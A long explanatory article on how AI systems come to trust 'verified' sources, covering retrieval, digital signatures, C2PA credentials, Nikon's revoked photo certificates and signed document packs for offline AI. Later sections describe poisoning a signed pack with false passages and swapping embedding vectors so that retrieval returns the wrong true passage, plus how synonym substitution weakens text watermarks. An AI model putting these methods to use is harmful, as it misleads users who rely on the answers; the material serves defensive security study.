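# Who verifies the verified sources that AI systems are told to trust

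## What a verified source is and how an AI system comes to rely on it

A verified source is a document, dataset or website that a person or organisation has marked as reliable and that a developer has set an AI system to prefer. The mark may be a cryptographic signature on a file, a reviewer's name at the foot of a health page, a journal's peer review, a place in a licensed database, or a government web address. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce fluent text whether or not it is true, and readers can check an answer more easily when it quotes a reputable page. Relying on verified sources leaves much of the work of judging information to whoever marked the source and whoever decided to trust that mark.

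In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. The chatbot answers "one day" and links to the national food agency.

The chatbot's answer is based on a passage of perhaps 150 words from a longer page on leftovers. The chatbot's software found the passage in an index, a searchable copy of a great many pages, which had last been refreshed some weeks earlier. The agency's pages are in the index because of a curator, meaning whoever decides what enters a collection that AI systems rely on. This curator works for the chatbot company and approved the agency's whole website, several thousand pages, at once. The publisher, the agency's web office, put the page up and can change it at any time. The page's author, a staff writer, condensed a laboratory report on *Bacillus cereus*, a bacterium whose spores survive cooking. A microbiologist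 reviewed the author's work and gave the 2023 sign-off at the foot of the page. A sign-off is a named person's or body's statement that they checked and approved the content on a given date.

Only the author and the microbiologist compared the claim with any evidence, and they did so once. The curator probably never opened the page. The user sees the agency's name but none of this history. Nobody checked the sentence on the user's screen, because the model composed it a second or two before the user read it.

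People have always taken most of what they know from others. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a 2026 Google paper by Marchal, Chan and colleagues, starts from the observation that no one has the time or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of scientists, journalists and other experts. But someone who reads an agency's own site has at least chosen to go there, while someone who reads a chatbot's answer relies on a choice that a developer made earlier for every user.

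### Four routes to trust

Developers lead a system to trust a source in four ways, and most products combine several of them.

One is the choice of training data. A developer trains a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. As Marchal and colleagues note, this process stores a vast amount of information about the world in the parameters. What the developer includes, leaves out or repeats therefore shapes what the model later states without looking anything up. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on more than three passes over Wikipedia and less than half a pass over a far larger crawl of the web, because it regarded Wikipedia as the better text. This kind of trust gives the user no link to follow and is hard to withdraw. If the food agency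 takes its page down, the parameters stay the same until someone trains the model again.

Licensed feeds and lists of allowed sites take effect when a user asks a question. A licensed feed is content that a publisher supplies under contract, such as a news agency's wire or a drug database. With a list of allowed sites, the search tool returns pages only from the listed addresses. Ordinary software enforces the list, so this is the firmest of the four routes. But it is coarse, because curators usually approve publishers or whole domains rather than single pages. A forgotten press release from 2011 gets the same approval as the page the microbiologist signed.

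When a collection is broad, search ranking determines which documents an AI system uses. RAND's *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide from the American research institute, lists signals that developers can use to score documents, including citation counts, the author's institutional affiliation, how well a text fits the topic, and standard measures of search quality. According to RAND, such filters and scores help ensure that a model draws only on vetted documents. "Vetted" seems too strong, since a program can record how often a work was cited and who employed its author without anyone reading it. RAND's page also illustrates how claims can gain authority when an institution repeats them. It takes its definition of provenance from IBM and part of its account of data tracking from Cleanlab, a startup, and then lists a Cleanlab product among its ready-made solutions. The advice may well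 be sound, but a chatbot that ranks by affiliation would attribute it to RAND.

The remaining route is a plain-language instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a developer gives a model before the user's question. The prompt may include a line such as "for food safety, prefer the national agency and cite it". Models usually follow such lines, but software doesn't enforce them the way it keeps a search tool within its list. Such a line takes almost no effort to write, and an employee with the right access can change it in a minute without users noticing.

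An outside observer often cannot tell whether an answer came from the model's training or from its search. The model may have learned the one-day figure in training and written it down regardless of what the search returned, in which case the agency page it links to had no effect on the answer.

### How retrieval works

In retrieval, an AI system searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Beforehand, software splits each document into passages, commonly a few hundred words each. A second, smaller model converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. The software then stores the passages and their embeddings together in an index.

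The software also converts the question into a list of numbers and finds the passages whose lists are closest to it. Many systems add keyword matching, and many re-sort the best few dozen results with a slower, more thorough model. This re-sorting can use authority scores of the kind RAND describes. The software then gives the top few passages, along with the system prompt and the question, to the language model that writes the answer.

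Similarity search measures how closely a passage's subject matches the user's question, which doesn't separate true passages from false ones. A page with the false claim that cooked rice keeps for ten days matches the question about as closely as the agency's page does, and more closely for some wordings. Whether the system relies on the true passage therefore depends on which sources the curator let in and how the ranking weighs them.

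The index also holds copies, so the chatbot may keep quoting an old version of the agency's page after the agency corrects it, until the next refresh. The model usually receives plain text, because converting a web page or PDF removes the formatting and any digital signature the file carried. Unless the developer's software checked the signature before the conversion, the model has only the text and perhaps a label naming the source. The model has no way to check that the label is accurate.

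### What a digital signature covers

A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved the exact contents of a file. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. Both are very large numbers. To sign a file, software runs it through a hash function, which reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits. Even a small edit, such as changing "one day" to "nine days", gives a completely different fingerprint. The software then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, and nobody can feasibly forge a matching signature without the private key.

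The mathematics ties a file to a key, but it doesn't show that the key belongs to the food agency. An authority vouches for that by issuing a certificate. The checking program compares the certificate with its trust list, the list of signers whose signatures it accepts. The authority can later revoke (withdraw) a certificate, as Nikon had to do in 2025 with the certificates behind its signed photographs.

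The best-known use of signatures for media is Content Credentials, a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A Content Credential is a signed record of content's provenance, meaning where it came from and what people or programs have done to it since. The record is made up of attestations, which are signed claims about the content, such as who made it, with what device, or who reviewed it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) warns that this information is easily lost when someone takes a screenshot, resizes the content or changes the file format. A missing credential is therefore weak evidence about the content.

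When the credential survives, a checking program can give a definite result. In OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a manual for developers, the result for an image includes the issuer's name, where available, and one of four states: trusted, valid, invalid or not present. Roughly, a valid record is intact, and a trusted one also comes from a signer on the trust list. None of the four states means that what the image shows is true. OpenAI tells developers to treat a detected signal as evidence of that one signal, not as a complete history of the file.

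C2PA also acknowledges this limit. In a white paper on Content Credentials, C2PA (2025) disclaims any "value judgments" about whether provenance data is true and promises only to check that the data is well-formed and free from tampering. C2PA repeats this in its explainer and adds that the check also covers whether the signer is on a trust list. The disclaimer applies to the record of origin itself, not just the content, so a signer can attach a false history to a photograph and the history will validate. The record can also be incomplete. C2PA allows a later signer to issue a new credential for a file with gaps in its history, and from then on trust in the file depends on trust in that signer.

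### Five properties behind one word

"Verified" can refer to any of five properties, and a source may have some of them without the others.

| Property | Meaning | What can establish it | How the rice page could lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The content comes from the person or body named on it | A signature with a certificate the reader trusts | A copycat site borrows the agency's logo |
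| Integrity | Nobody has altered the content since the signing | The signature | Someone edits "one day" to "nine days" |
| Competence | The signer knows the subject well enough to judge the claim | Qualifications, track record | A web editor signs off on microbiology |
| Truth at signing | The claim matched the facts on the date of the sign-off | The evidence, examined again by someone else | The laboratory report contained an error |
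| Truth now | The claim matches the facts today | A fresh check | New research changes the advice and the page stays up |

Cryptography can settle the first two rows, if the certificate is accurate and nobody has stolen the key, but it can't help with the other three. Even the link to competence is weaker than it seems, because in a large organisation the signing key often sits on a server that signs whatever the organisation publishes. A valid signature on the rice page would then show only that the page went through the agency's publishing system. The reader's only evidence that the microbiologist read it would be the line at the foot of the page.

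The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, ran into the ambiguity when it named its format for digital versions of documents such as diplomas and licences "verifiable credentials". A 2024 draft of W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* states, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." If a university signs a diploma for a student who cheated in every examination, the diploma will still pass verification. The format has since become official, and by May 2025 W3C had published all but two documents in the family as full web standards, according to its *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025).

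The last two rows of the table can diverge simply because time passes. An outdated approval is a sign-off that a page still displays after the facts have changed or the reviewer has withdrawn it. Such a page passes every cryptographic check because nobody has changed it. Integrity and present truth can even conflict. To keep the rice page true, someone has to edit it, which invalidates the old signature, and then find a competent person to approve the new text. An organisation short of reviewers will be tempted to leave the page alone.

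Some security specialists prefer to use the word "integrity" for all of this. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2025) counts accuracy, completeness and quality over time as parts of integrity, alongside protection from tampering, and calls for AI systems to maintain verifiable chains of trust from input through processing to output. This describes what users need well, but engineers have a quick and conclusive test for whether bytes have changed and no comparable test for accuracy. If one word covers both, people may assume that a system that has passed the first test is also accurate. It is safer to use "integrity" only to mean that content is unaltered, and to argue for its truth separately. A reader's comment beneath the essay asks what use it is to know that information is unaltered if it came from an unauthenticated source, which is a good reason to treat origin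 separately as well.

### A mark of origin that leaves accuracy open

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark the text their systems generate so that a machine can detect it. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, OpenAI said it would comply by adding an invisible watermark to text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU. The watermark indicates where text came from, but it does not verify that the text is accurate, determine who owns it, or prove that a person did or did not contribute to it, according to the summary of OpenAI's position in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). OpenAI also writes on its help pages that provenance signals "do not guarantee that content is accurate".

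The watermark could not do otherwise, because it works without regard to meaning. A model chooses each token partly at random, according to probabilities it has calculated. OpenAI's method, textGrain, uses a secret key to tilt those probabilities. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, a Chinese newspaper report (Fan 樊, 2026), gives a simplified example from Li Xiang, first author of the technical paper. Suppose the model would complete "the weather today is very" with "warm" or "cold" at even odds. Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70 per cent, and the other half lower it to 30. Averaged over all keys, the odds are unchanged, but a detector with the right key can look for the tilt across a long passage. The method tilts the probabilities in the same way whether a sentence gives rice one day or ten.

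A watermark can only indicate how likely it is that a text came from a particular source, whereas a digital signature gives a yes or a no. Fan reports that a detector set to wrongly flag about 1 per cent of unmarked text caught roughly 95 per cent of 400-token passages on psychology and 80 per cent of 200-token ones. In another test on 400-token texts, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92 per cent to 66, and replacing a quarter cut it to 17. Detection also varies by language. Across the 24 official languages of the EU, OpenAI measured rates from 69.0 per cent in Spanish down to 42.2 per cent in Romanian, before it strengthened the signal in the weaker languages. A curator who used such a detector to keep machine-written pages out of a collection would miss many of them, and would still not know whether the remaining pages were accurate.

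### The chain from source to answer

Suppose now that the source is what it appears to be. For the user to get a right answer from it, five things have to hold together:

- the claim was true when the reviewer signed it;
- it is still true;
- nobody has altered it;
- the system retrieves the right passage, one that does answer the question;
- the answer is faithful to that passage.

Faithfulness means that an answer matches what its cited source states, whether or not the source is right. A chatbot that changes the source's "one day" to "a few days" is being unfaithful.

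Write T, S, U, R and F for the five conditions in that order. The chance that all of them hold is

P(all five) = P(T) × P(S | T) × P(U | T, S) × P(R | T, S, U) × P(F | T, S, U, R)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the chance that a link holds given that all the earlier links have held. The factors are conditional because failures can cluster. For example, a long, badly organised page makes it harder for the software to pull out the right passage and for the model to report it correctly. A developer who measured each link in isolation and multiplied the results might therefore get the wrong overall probability.

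Suppose, using invented figures, that the reviewer is right 95 per cent of the time, that 97 per cent of the claims correctly approved are still true, and that 99 per cent of those are unaltered. Suppose also that retrieval succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and that the answer is then faithful to the source 90 per cent of the time. The probability that every step succeeds is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.74. About one answer in four would therefore involve a failure at some step, even though each step succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time.

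Often nobody has measured the conditional figures, and a developer knows only each link's overall failure rate. Suppose those rates are 5, 3, 1, 10 and 10 per cent. They add up to 29 per cent, so the chance that every link holds is at least 0.71, and it is exactly 0.71 if no two failures ever affect the same answer. If the failures overlap as much as possible, the chance can be as high as 0.90, because the weakest links each fail 10 per cent of the time.

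The arithmetic is mainly useful for showing which improvements would raise the total most. Raising the integrity figure from 0.99 to 1.00, which flawless signatures would achieve, adds less than one percentage point. Raising retrieval from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the total to 0.81. A library in which every claim was true, current and unaltered would also reach only 0.81, because the last two links lie outside the library. Measured error rates for legal research assistants, which search vetted collections, show that this problem occurs in practice. However, the 0.99 integrity figure assumes that nobody is attacking the page. It could fall a long way if someone had a motive to rewrite the rice page and a way in, and signatures are chiefly a defence against such attacks.

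Origin and competence are reasons for the value one gives the formula's first factor, P(T), rather than terms in the formula themselves. One would set P(T) at 0.95 instead of 0.6 because one knows that a microbiologist at the food agency approved the claim. If the name is false or the expert is working outside their field, the 0.95 is unjustified.

The 0.74 is the chance that the source led the user to a right answer. The chatbot's overall accuracy can be higher, because a model can also be right when a step in the chain fails. It may retrieve a useless passage and still correctly state from its training that rice keeps for a day, or it may garble an outdated figure and produce the current one by luck. If half of the answers with a failed step were right anyway, overall accuracy would be about 0.87. The extra 13 points do not come from the food agency, but its name may well appear beneath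 those answers too, and a user who never opens the link cannot tell them from the rest.

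## Nikon's photo certificates, issued and revoked in 2025

In August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6III camera sign photographs with Content Credentials. A user soon got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken, and in September Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued for the service. Nobody had broken the cryptography, and the signatures on the forgeries were as mathematically sound as those on genuine photographs.

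### How a camera signs a photograph

A signing camera holds a private key and a certificate. According to Fstoppers' *The Best Part of Nikon's Firmware 2.0 for the Z6 III*, the owner of a Z6III requests the certificate through Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, and loads it onto the camera. After that the camera needs no connection, since cameras can sign offline with keys stored on the device, according to C2PA's *FAQs*.

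When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera's built-in software (firmware) writes a Content Credential, which C2PA also calls a manifest. The manifest contains assertions, which are individual statements about the image, and a claim that connects them to the signer. A digital signature makes later changes to the manifest detectable. Every manifest must include an assertion that lists actions, such as "created" or "edited", and another called the "hard binding". The hard binding typically contains a hash of the image data, so a manifest moved to a different picture will not match it.

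The checking program tests the signature, recomputes the hash, and traces the certificate back to the authority that issued it, which should be on the trust list. The validation chapter of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, also includes a step for checking revocation.

The signer here is the camera. Perry and Scouten (2025) distinguish the signature of the tool that made a file from an optional signature by a person or organisation in *C2PA & CAWG*, a presentation on how the scheme works. Without the optional signature, a signed photograph carries an assurance about the camera but none from the photographer.

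### Who admits signers and who audits them

C2PA's steering committee governs admission, and a task force runs it. The committee has included Google, Meta, OpenAI, Amazon and Sony, and TikTok joined in July 2026, according to C2PA's *News*. The task force's co-chairs include employees of Arm and Google, according to *Raising the bar for trust* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, a sister group founded by Adobe and others to promote the standard. Some of these companies, including Sony, also make products that sign content.

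A manufacturer that wants its product admitted to the programme signs a legal agreement, submits diagrams and documents, and answers questions from staff, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. The manufacturer has to explain in the documents how the product stores its keys and resists abuse. If C2PA is satisfied, it issues a letter, which the manufacturer takes to a certificate authority. One such authority, SSL.com, then confirms the applicant's business registration and contact details, among other things, according to its *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*.

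When the programme opened on 4 June 2025, it had no auditors. Three weeks earlier, Scott Perry, a governance consultant who helped design it, had explained that applicants would simply assert that they met the requirements, because C2PA had no way yet to enforce them. His remarks are recorded in ToIP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025), a summary from Trust over IP, an industry group for digital identity. Google's NotebookLM wrote the summary and Perry verified it, but it gives the year of the talk incorrectly as 2024.

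### The forged photographs

Nikon released firmware 2.00 for the Z6III on 27 August 2025, twelve weeks after C2PA's admission programme began. It aimed the new signing service mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Nikon called the function a beta but made it available to the public.

On 3 September, Adam Horshack, a photographer who also writes software, announced that Nikon's Z6III could apply credentials to photos it hadn't taken. He posted the finding as snapsy (2025) in the forum thread *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available*. The camera has a function that combines several images into one picture. That function accepted image data from outside the camera without checking where it came from, and the firmware signed the result as the camera's own photograph.

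His first demonstration was a picture of the words "Hacked by Horshack!", captured on a second camera with no credentials. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that the picture passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check. Later that month he had the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. This time the signed file contained a digital copy of the source image, not a photograph of a screen.

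C2PA states in its FAQs that faking credentials "would require breaking current cryptographic standards". That is true of producing a signature without the key. But most people who read an FAQ will take it to mean getting a false picture through the check, and one oversight in a camera's firmware was enough to allow that. C2PA also tells consumers in the FAQs that they can trust that the data was captured correctly because a "trusted implementation" signed it. It is more careful in its white paper, where it says the credentials are no cure-all for misinformation and, as noted earlier, declines to judge whether a record of origin is true. The pug picture fits the white paper's account, because its stated origin was false even though nobody had altered it since the signing.

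Nikon quickly suspended the service, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) carried the notice on 5 September. Later that month, Nikon emailed registered users that it would invalidate all certificates issued between the launch and the suspension. According to the email, as printed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, credentials on existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Photographers who had used the camera honestly therefore lost their proof too, but Nikon had little choice because a signature on a forgery looks the same as one on a real photograph.

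The practical harm was probably small. *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise, reasons that few people used the credentials yet. It proposes that the member companies examine each other's firmware for such gaps, even if that delays new cameras. Thom Hogan, in Z System User's *Content Inauthentication*, blames Nikon for not having reliable outside testers. Both remedies seem broadly right to me, because they call for outsiders who try to break a camera's security, which the admission paperwork did not provide.

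 In this case the adversary was a customer with two cameras.

### Why revocation did not end the matter

Nikon stopped issuing new certificates when it suspended the service, but the old ones were still in people's cameras. A Z6III deletes its certificate when it next synchronises with Nikon Imaging Cloud. Until then it can keep signing photos, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explained, and an owner can keep the certificate by keeping the camera offline.

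The checking tools were a bigger problem. C2PA's open-source software could test whether a certificate had been revoked, but the available tools did not run the test by default. Horshack's forgeries failed when he forced the test but still passed with the default settings. He filed a request to make the test the default in c2patool, a widely used checking program, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could. The online revocation check still depends on a policy setting in a later release of the library, docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.2*.

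Looking up online whether a certificate has been revoked takes time, fails without a connection, and reveals to the certificate authority which certificate someone is examining. As a substitute, C2PA's design lets a time-stamping authority, a kind of online notary, confirm that a signature existed at a given moment. A program checking the signature can then establish that the signer's certificate was valid at that moment, even if the certificate authority has revoked it since. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the program therefore doesn't need to check for revocation online.

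That works well for a stolen key when the owner knows the date of the theft, because signatures from before the theft are still good. It works badly for the Z6III, whose flaw was there from the day of release. A forgery signed on 3 September was signed with a certificate that was valid on 3 September. The result depends on which rule the checking program follows:

| Rule in the checking program | Forgery signed before the revocation | Honest photo signed before the revocation | Picture signed later by an offline camera |
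|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore revocation | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Reject only signatures made after the revocation | Passes | Passes | Fails, if the date is reliable |
| Reject every signature from a revoked certificate | Fails | Fails | Fails |

In its email, Nikon calls for the rule in the bottom row. The rule in the middle row also needs a date from outside the camera, because the owner can set the camera's clock to any date. An authority can backdate a revocation so that the middle rule gives the same result as the bottom one, but this has no effect on a program that never checks for revocations.

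### What browsers did to DigiNotar

Web browsers depend on the same kind of certificate, and in 2011 they had to withdraw trust from an entire issuer, the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar. That summer an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains that someone used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. The Google certificate was discovered in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome.

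Google, Mozilla and Microsoft then removed DigiNotar from the lists of authorities their browsers trusted, or blocked it outright. They could do this without DigiNotar's cooperation and without a complete list of the false certificates, which nobody had. Once users received the software updates, their browsers rejected DigiNotar's certificates by default. This also hurt honest customers, including the Dutch government, which had to rush to replace certificates on its own websites. DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of September.

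The withdrawal worked because a few companies controlled most of the checking software, could update it remotely, and were willing to break working websites. Nikon controlled only the signing of photographs. Many websites and open-source tools did the checking, their operators each chose their own settings, and no one could push a change to all of them. C2PA can remove a certificate authority from its trust list, but if that authority serves several manufacturers, customers of all of them lose their proof, including those whose manufacturer did nothing wrong.

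Browser makers also have power over certificate authorities between crises. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the industry's common rulebook, states in the version dated 3 December 2026 that its requirements bind no authority until software suppliers adopt and enforce them. Suppliers enforce even the paperwork rules. In January 2026 D-Trust, a German authority, uploaded its auditors' letters to a shared database 12 days after the deadline. It had to file a public incident report (Martorano, in *D-Trust*), which was still awaiting an update scheduled for October. C2PA's launch arrangements, which took applicants at their word, included no comparable enforcement.

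### What had changed by late 2026

Nikon's service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, almost a year after the suspension, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026). News outlets do not appear to have reported a restart since then. An undated page on Nikon's Canadian site promotes the service without mentioning the suspension.

C2PA has tightened its rules for admission. In the scheme's early years, its public checking site accepted signers from an interim trust list. C2PA closed that list to new entries on 1 January 2026 in favour of an official one with a published policy for certificate authorities. It has also added a list of approved time-stamping authorities. Certificates now record an assurance level, which indicates how confident C2PA is in the product's security. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had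 expressed interest, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

However, content signed during the lifetime of an interim certificate will always count as valid under the older rules. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's undated page on trust lists, which also describes the freeze, the public checking site still uses the old interim list and will change "at some point".

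Outside audits are harder to find. In November 2025 Perry and Scouten listed the programme's known threats, including key theft and misuse of a signing product. The latter fairly describes what Horshack had done. Their slides tentatively scheduled independent attestation for "2Q2026?", but C2PA's announcements up to the end of July 2026 do not report that it has begun. The July guidance calls a place on the list of approved products "an independent signal" of quality, but it mentions no outside auditor.

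In September 2026 Apple published the design of Reference Image, a mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that works outside C2PA. The phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, and Apple's servers develop the picture and sign the result, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Signing that early should prevent substitution between the sensor and the signature, which is what happened with the Z6III. But the user has to trust Apple's servers, and developers objected that someone could still photograph a screen. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomed the feature after campaigning for something like it for more than a decade, but noted unanswered questions.

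Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* addresses the screen problem by testing whether the subject was three-dimensional. The heise column calls the problem overrated, because a picture of the US president signed by an unknown person in a village would convince nobody. That is a reasonable point about a picture editor who knows the photographers, but it is less reassuring for software that checks only whether the signature is valid.

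### Whether AI systems use the credentials

It is not clear that any AI system uses Content Credentials to decide which sources to trust. C2PA's deployment guidance names none, though some may exist. The guidance describes people uploading files to a checking site, and platforms such as LinkedIn and YouTube showing credentials to their users. C2PA's documents discuss AI mostly as a producer of content that needs a label. A white paper described in C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) sets out a new assertion that records which model made a file and how much human oversight there was.

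Chatbots mainly retrieve text, but the C2PA standard was developed around media files. In September 2025, C2PA still listed text formats among those that could not carry an embedded credential. Version 2.3, released in February 2026, added support for plain text documents. For a web article, the publisher's signature would be more useful than a camera's. IPTC, the news industry's standards body, keeps a separate list of verified news publishers. Each certificate may be used to sign for only one organisation, and the authority that issues it must run a service for looking up revocations.

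A developer who wanted a chatbot to prefer signed sources would have to check the signatures before converting the files to plain text, choose a trust list, and make sure revocation lookup was on. With the default settings of September 2025, the chatbot would have treated the pug image as a preferred source.

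## Signed document packs for offline AI systems

An AI system on a ship, at a remote industrial site or inside a closed military network can't search the web, so someone has to bring documents to it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) proposed delivering them as signed knowledge packs in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*. A knowledge pack is a bundle of short passages with a manifest, a file that lists the hash of everything in the bundle. The publisher signs the manifest, and the device loads the pack for the language model to read only if the signature and hashes are valid.

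A month later, the same two researchers published an attack on their own scheme. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) showed that whoever controls the signing can choose which passage the device finds for a question without changing the text of any passage in the pack. Both work for securagen.ai, an Athens company that develops commercial software in this field and paid for the study. They released their code and data, and one remedy they recommend, discarding the publisher's vectors, requires no special product.

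### Why packs carry ready-made vectors

An embedding is a vector, or arrow, in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Retrieval software finds passages close to a question by measuring the angle between the question's vector and each passage's vector. It usually uses the cosine of this angle, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Calculating embeddings is slow on a small computer. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board machine, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis needed about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages, but only about 4.5 milliseconds to check the signature and hashes of a finished pack. So it makes sense for the publisher to calculate the embeddings on a fast machine and ship them with the text under the same signature.

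### Keys, editors and a public log

The document pack in *Signed but Steerable* uses protections taken from software update systems. The holder of a content key can add passages, but replacing or deleting one requires signatures from several editors, so one corrupt editor can't alone change existing advice, such as the advice on rice. The device also tracks version numbers and rejects any pack older than the one it has. Otherwise, someone could give it an outdated pack whose signature was still valid.

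In their first study, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried nine attacks on the update process, and a device that checked only signatures and hashes accepted six of them. A stricter checker, which also looked at sequence numbers, expiry dates, revoked keys and compatibility with the device's embedding model, eventually rejected those six. An early version accepted a pack signed with a revoked key because it looked up the key named in the manifest instead of the key used to sign the pack.

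The remaining protection is a log of changes modelled on Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed after the DigiNotar break-in so that nobody could issue a web certificate in secret. Entries are added to such a log but never changed or removed. Software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains as the fingerprint of the whole log. Altering or removing an old entry would change the fingerprint. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes, few enough to fit in a pack. The device can store the last fingerprint it received and require proof that the new log extends the old one.

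A log makes changes hard to hide, but somebody has to read it to catch a bad one. An offline device also can't easily tell if a publisher has made a log specially for it, because it can't compare its copy with those on other devices.

### True text, false vectors

These protections tie a pack's contents to keys and to a history, but none of them shows that a vector came from the passage beside it. The publisher is supposed to calculate each vector from its passage with an agreed embedding model, yet the signature would be just as valid if the publisher put in any other list of numbers.

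Suppose a ship's cook asks the galley's AI assistant how long cooked rice keeps. The pack contains the food agency's passage, which gives one day, and another correct passage, which gives two years for dry rice in a sealed jar. A dishonest signer replaces the vector used to find the dry-rice passage with one that closely matches the cook's question, so the device retrieves that passage first. A reviewer who read the whole pack would find every sentence true, and the signature, hashes and log would all be in order. The text is current and unaltered, but the attacker has broken the retrieval step.

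The attacker has to be a dishonest insider or someone who has stolen a key or broken into the machine that builds the packs. The rule about several editors helps less than one might expect, because it treats adding as the safe operation. Someone with only a content key can add a harmless-looking passage and give it any vector.

Someone who can sign a pack could also put false text in it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this in their first study. They wrote five false passages for each of 30 questions that the model had been answering correctly, and signed the pack properly. The model then got none of the 30 right and gave the attacker's answer to 14. A reviewer can catch false text by reading it but can't read a vector, so the vector attack mainly threatens packs whose text someone reviews, which are the packs that users have most reason to trust.

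### The margin law

The obvious defence is for the device to recalculate each vector from its passage and compare. Even with an honest publisher the two results may not match to the last digit, because computers round numbers and different processors add them up in different orders. The checker therefore has to allow some difference. It sets a tolerance, τ, and accepts a shipped vector if the cosine between that vector and its own version is at least τ. The allowed angle is then

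α = arccos τ

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out how much an attacker can do within that angle. Take a question for which the right passage honestly ranks first. Let θ(right) be the angle between the question and the right passage, and θ(rival) the angle between the question and the nearest wrong passage. The margin is the difference:

m = θ(rival) − θ(right)

The attacker does best by turning the rival's vector straight towards the question through the full angle α. No vector that the checker accepts can come closer to the question than θ(rival) − α, and any other wrong passage would start further away. The rival takes first place if

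θ(rival) − α < θ(right), which is the same as m < α

Under the margin law, a query is exposed when the margin between the right passage and its nearest rival is smaller than α, the angle the checker tolerates. An operator can calculate the share of exposed queries from untampered vectors and a record of past questions, without running an attack.

Suppose the right passage lies 50 degrees from the question and the next-closest passage lies 53 degrees away. A tolerance of 0.999 lets an attacker move the second passage 2.56 degrees closer, to 50.44 degrees, so it still ranks second. A tolerance of 0.998, which looks almost the same on a configuration page, allows 3.62 degrees, so the second passage can reach 49.38 degrees and rank first.

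Even a tolerance of 0.999 is safe in this example only if the attacker moves a single vector. An attacker who also turns the right passage's vector away from the question doubles the available angle to 5.12 degrees, and the rival passage outranks it. Protecting a 3-degree margin would then require a tolerance of about 0.9997. The study's exposure figures assume that the attacker moves one vector, so they are low in this respect.

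### How small the margins are

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured margins in five collections of English text, using two embedding models, BGE-M3 and the smaller MiniLM. One collection was Wikipedia passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and the others covered science, nutrition, finance and debating arguments. The median margin by which the right passage won ranged from 2.1 to 7.4 degrees. The table gives the exposed share of SQuAD queries at several tolerances. In the last two columns, the attacker knows which passage the user needs and some other questions about it, but not how the user will word the question.

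| Tolerance (cosine) | Allowed angle | Exposed, BGE-M3 | Exposed, MiniLM | Wording unknown, BGE-M3 | Wording unknown, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% | 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% | 44.0% |

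Small devices often calculate with 8-bit whole numbers to save time, which shifts the vectors considerably. To set the tolerance in the bottom row, the researchers compared 8-bit and full-precision results for MiniLM on the Raspberry Pi and chose a value that about 99.9 per cent of honestly computed vectors would pass. That value, 0.904, allows a difference of 25 degrees, which is larger than nearly every margin. It left 98 to 100 per cent of queries exposed across the five collections.

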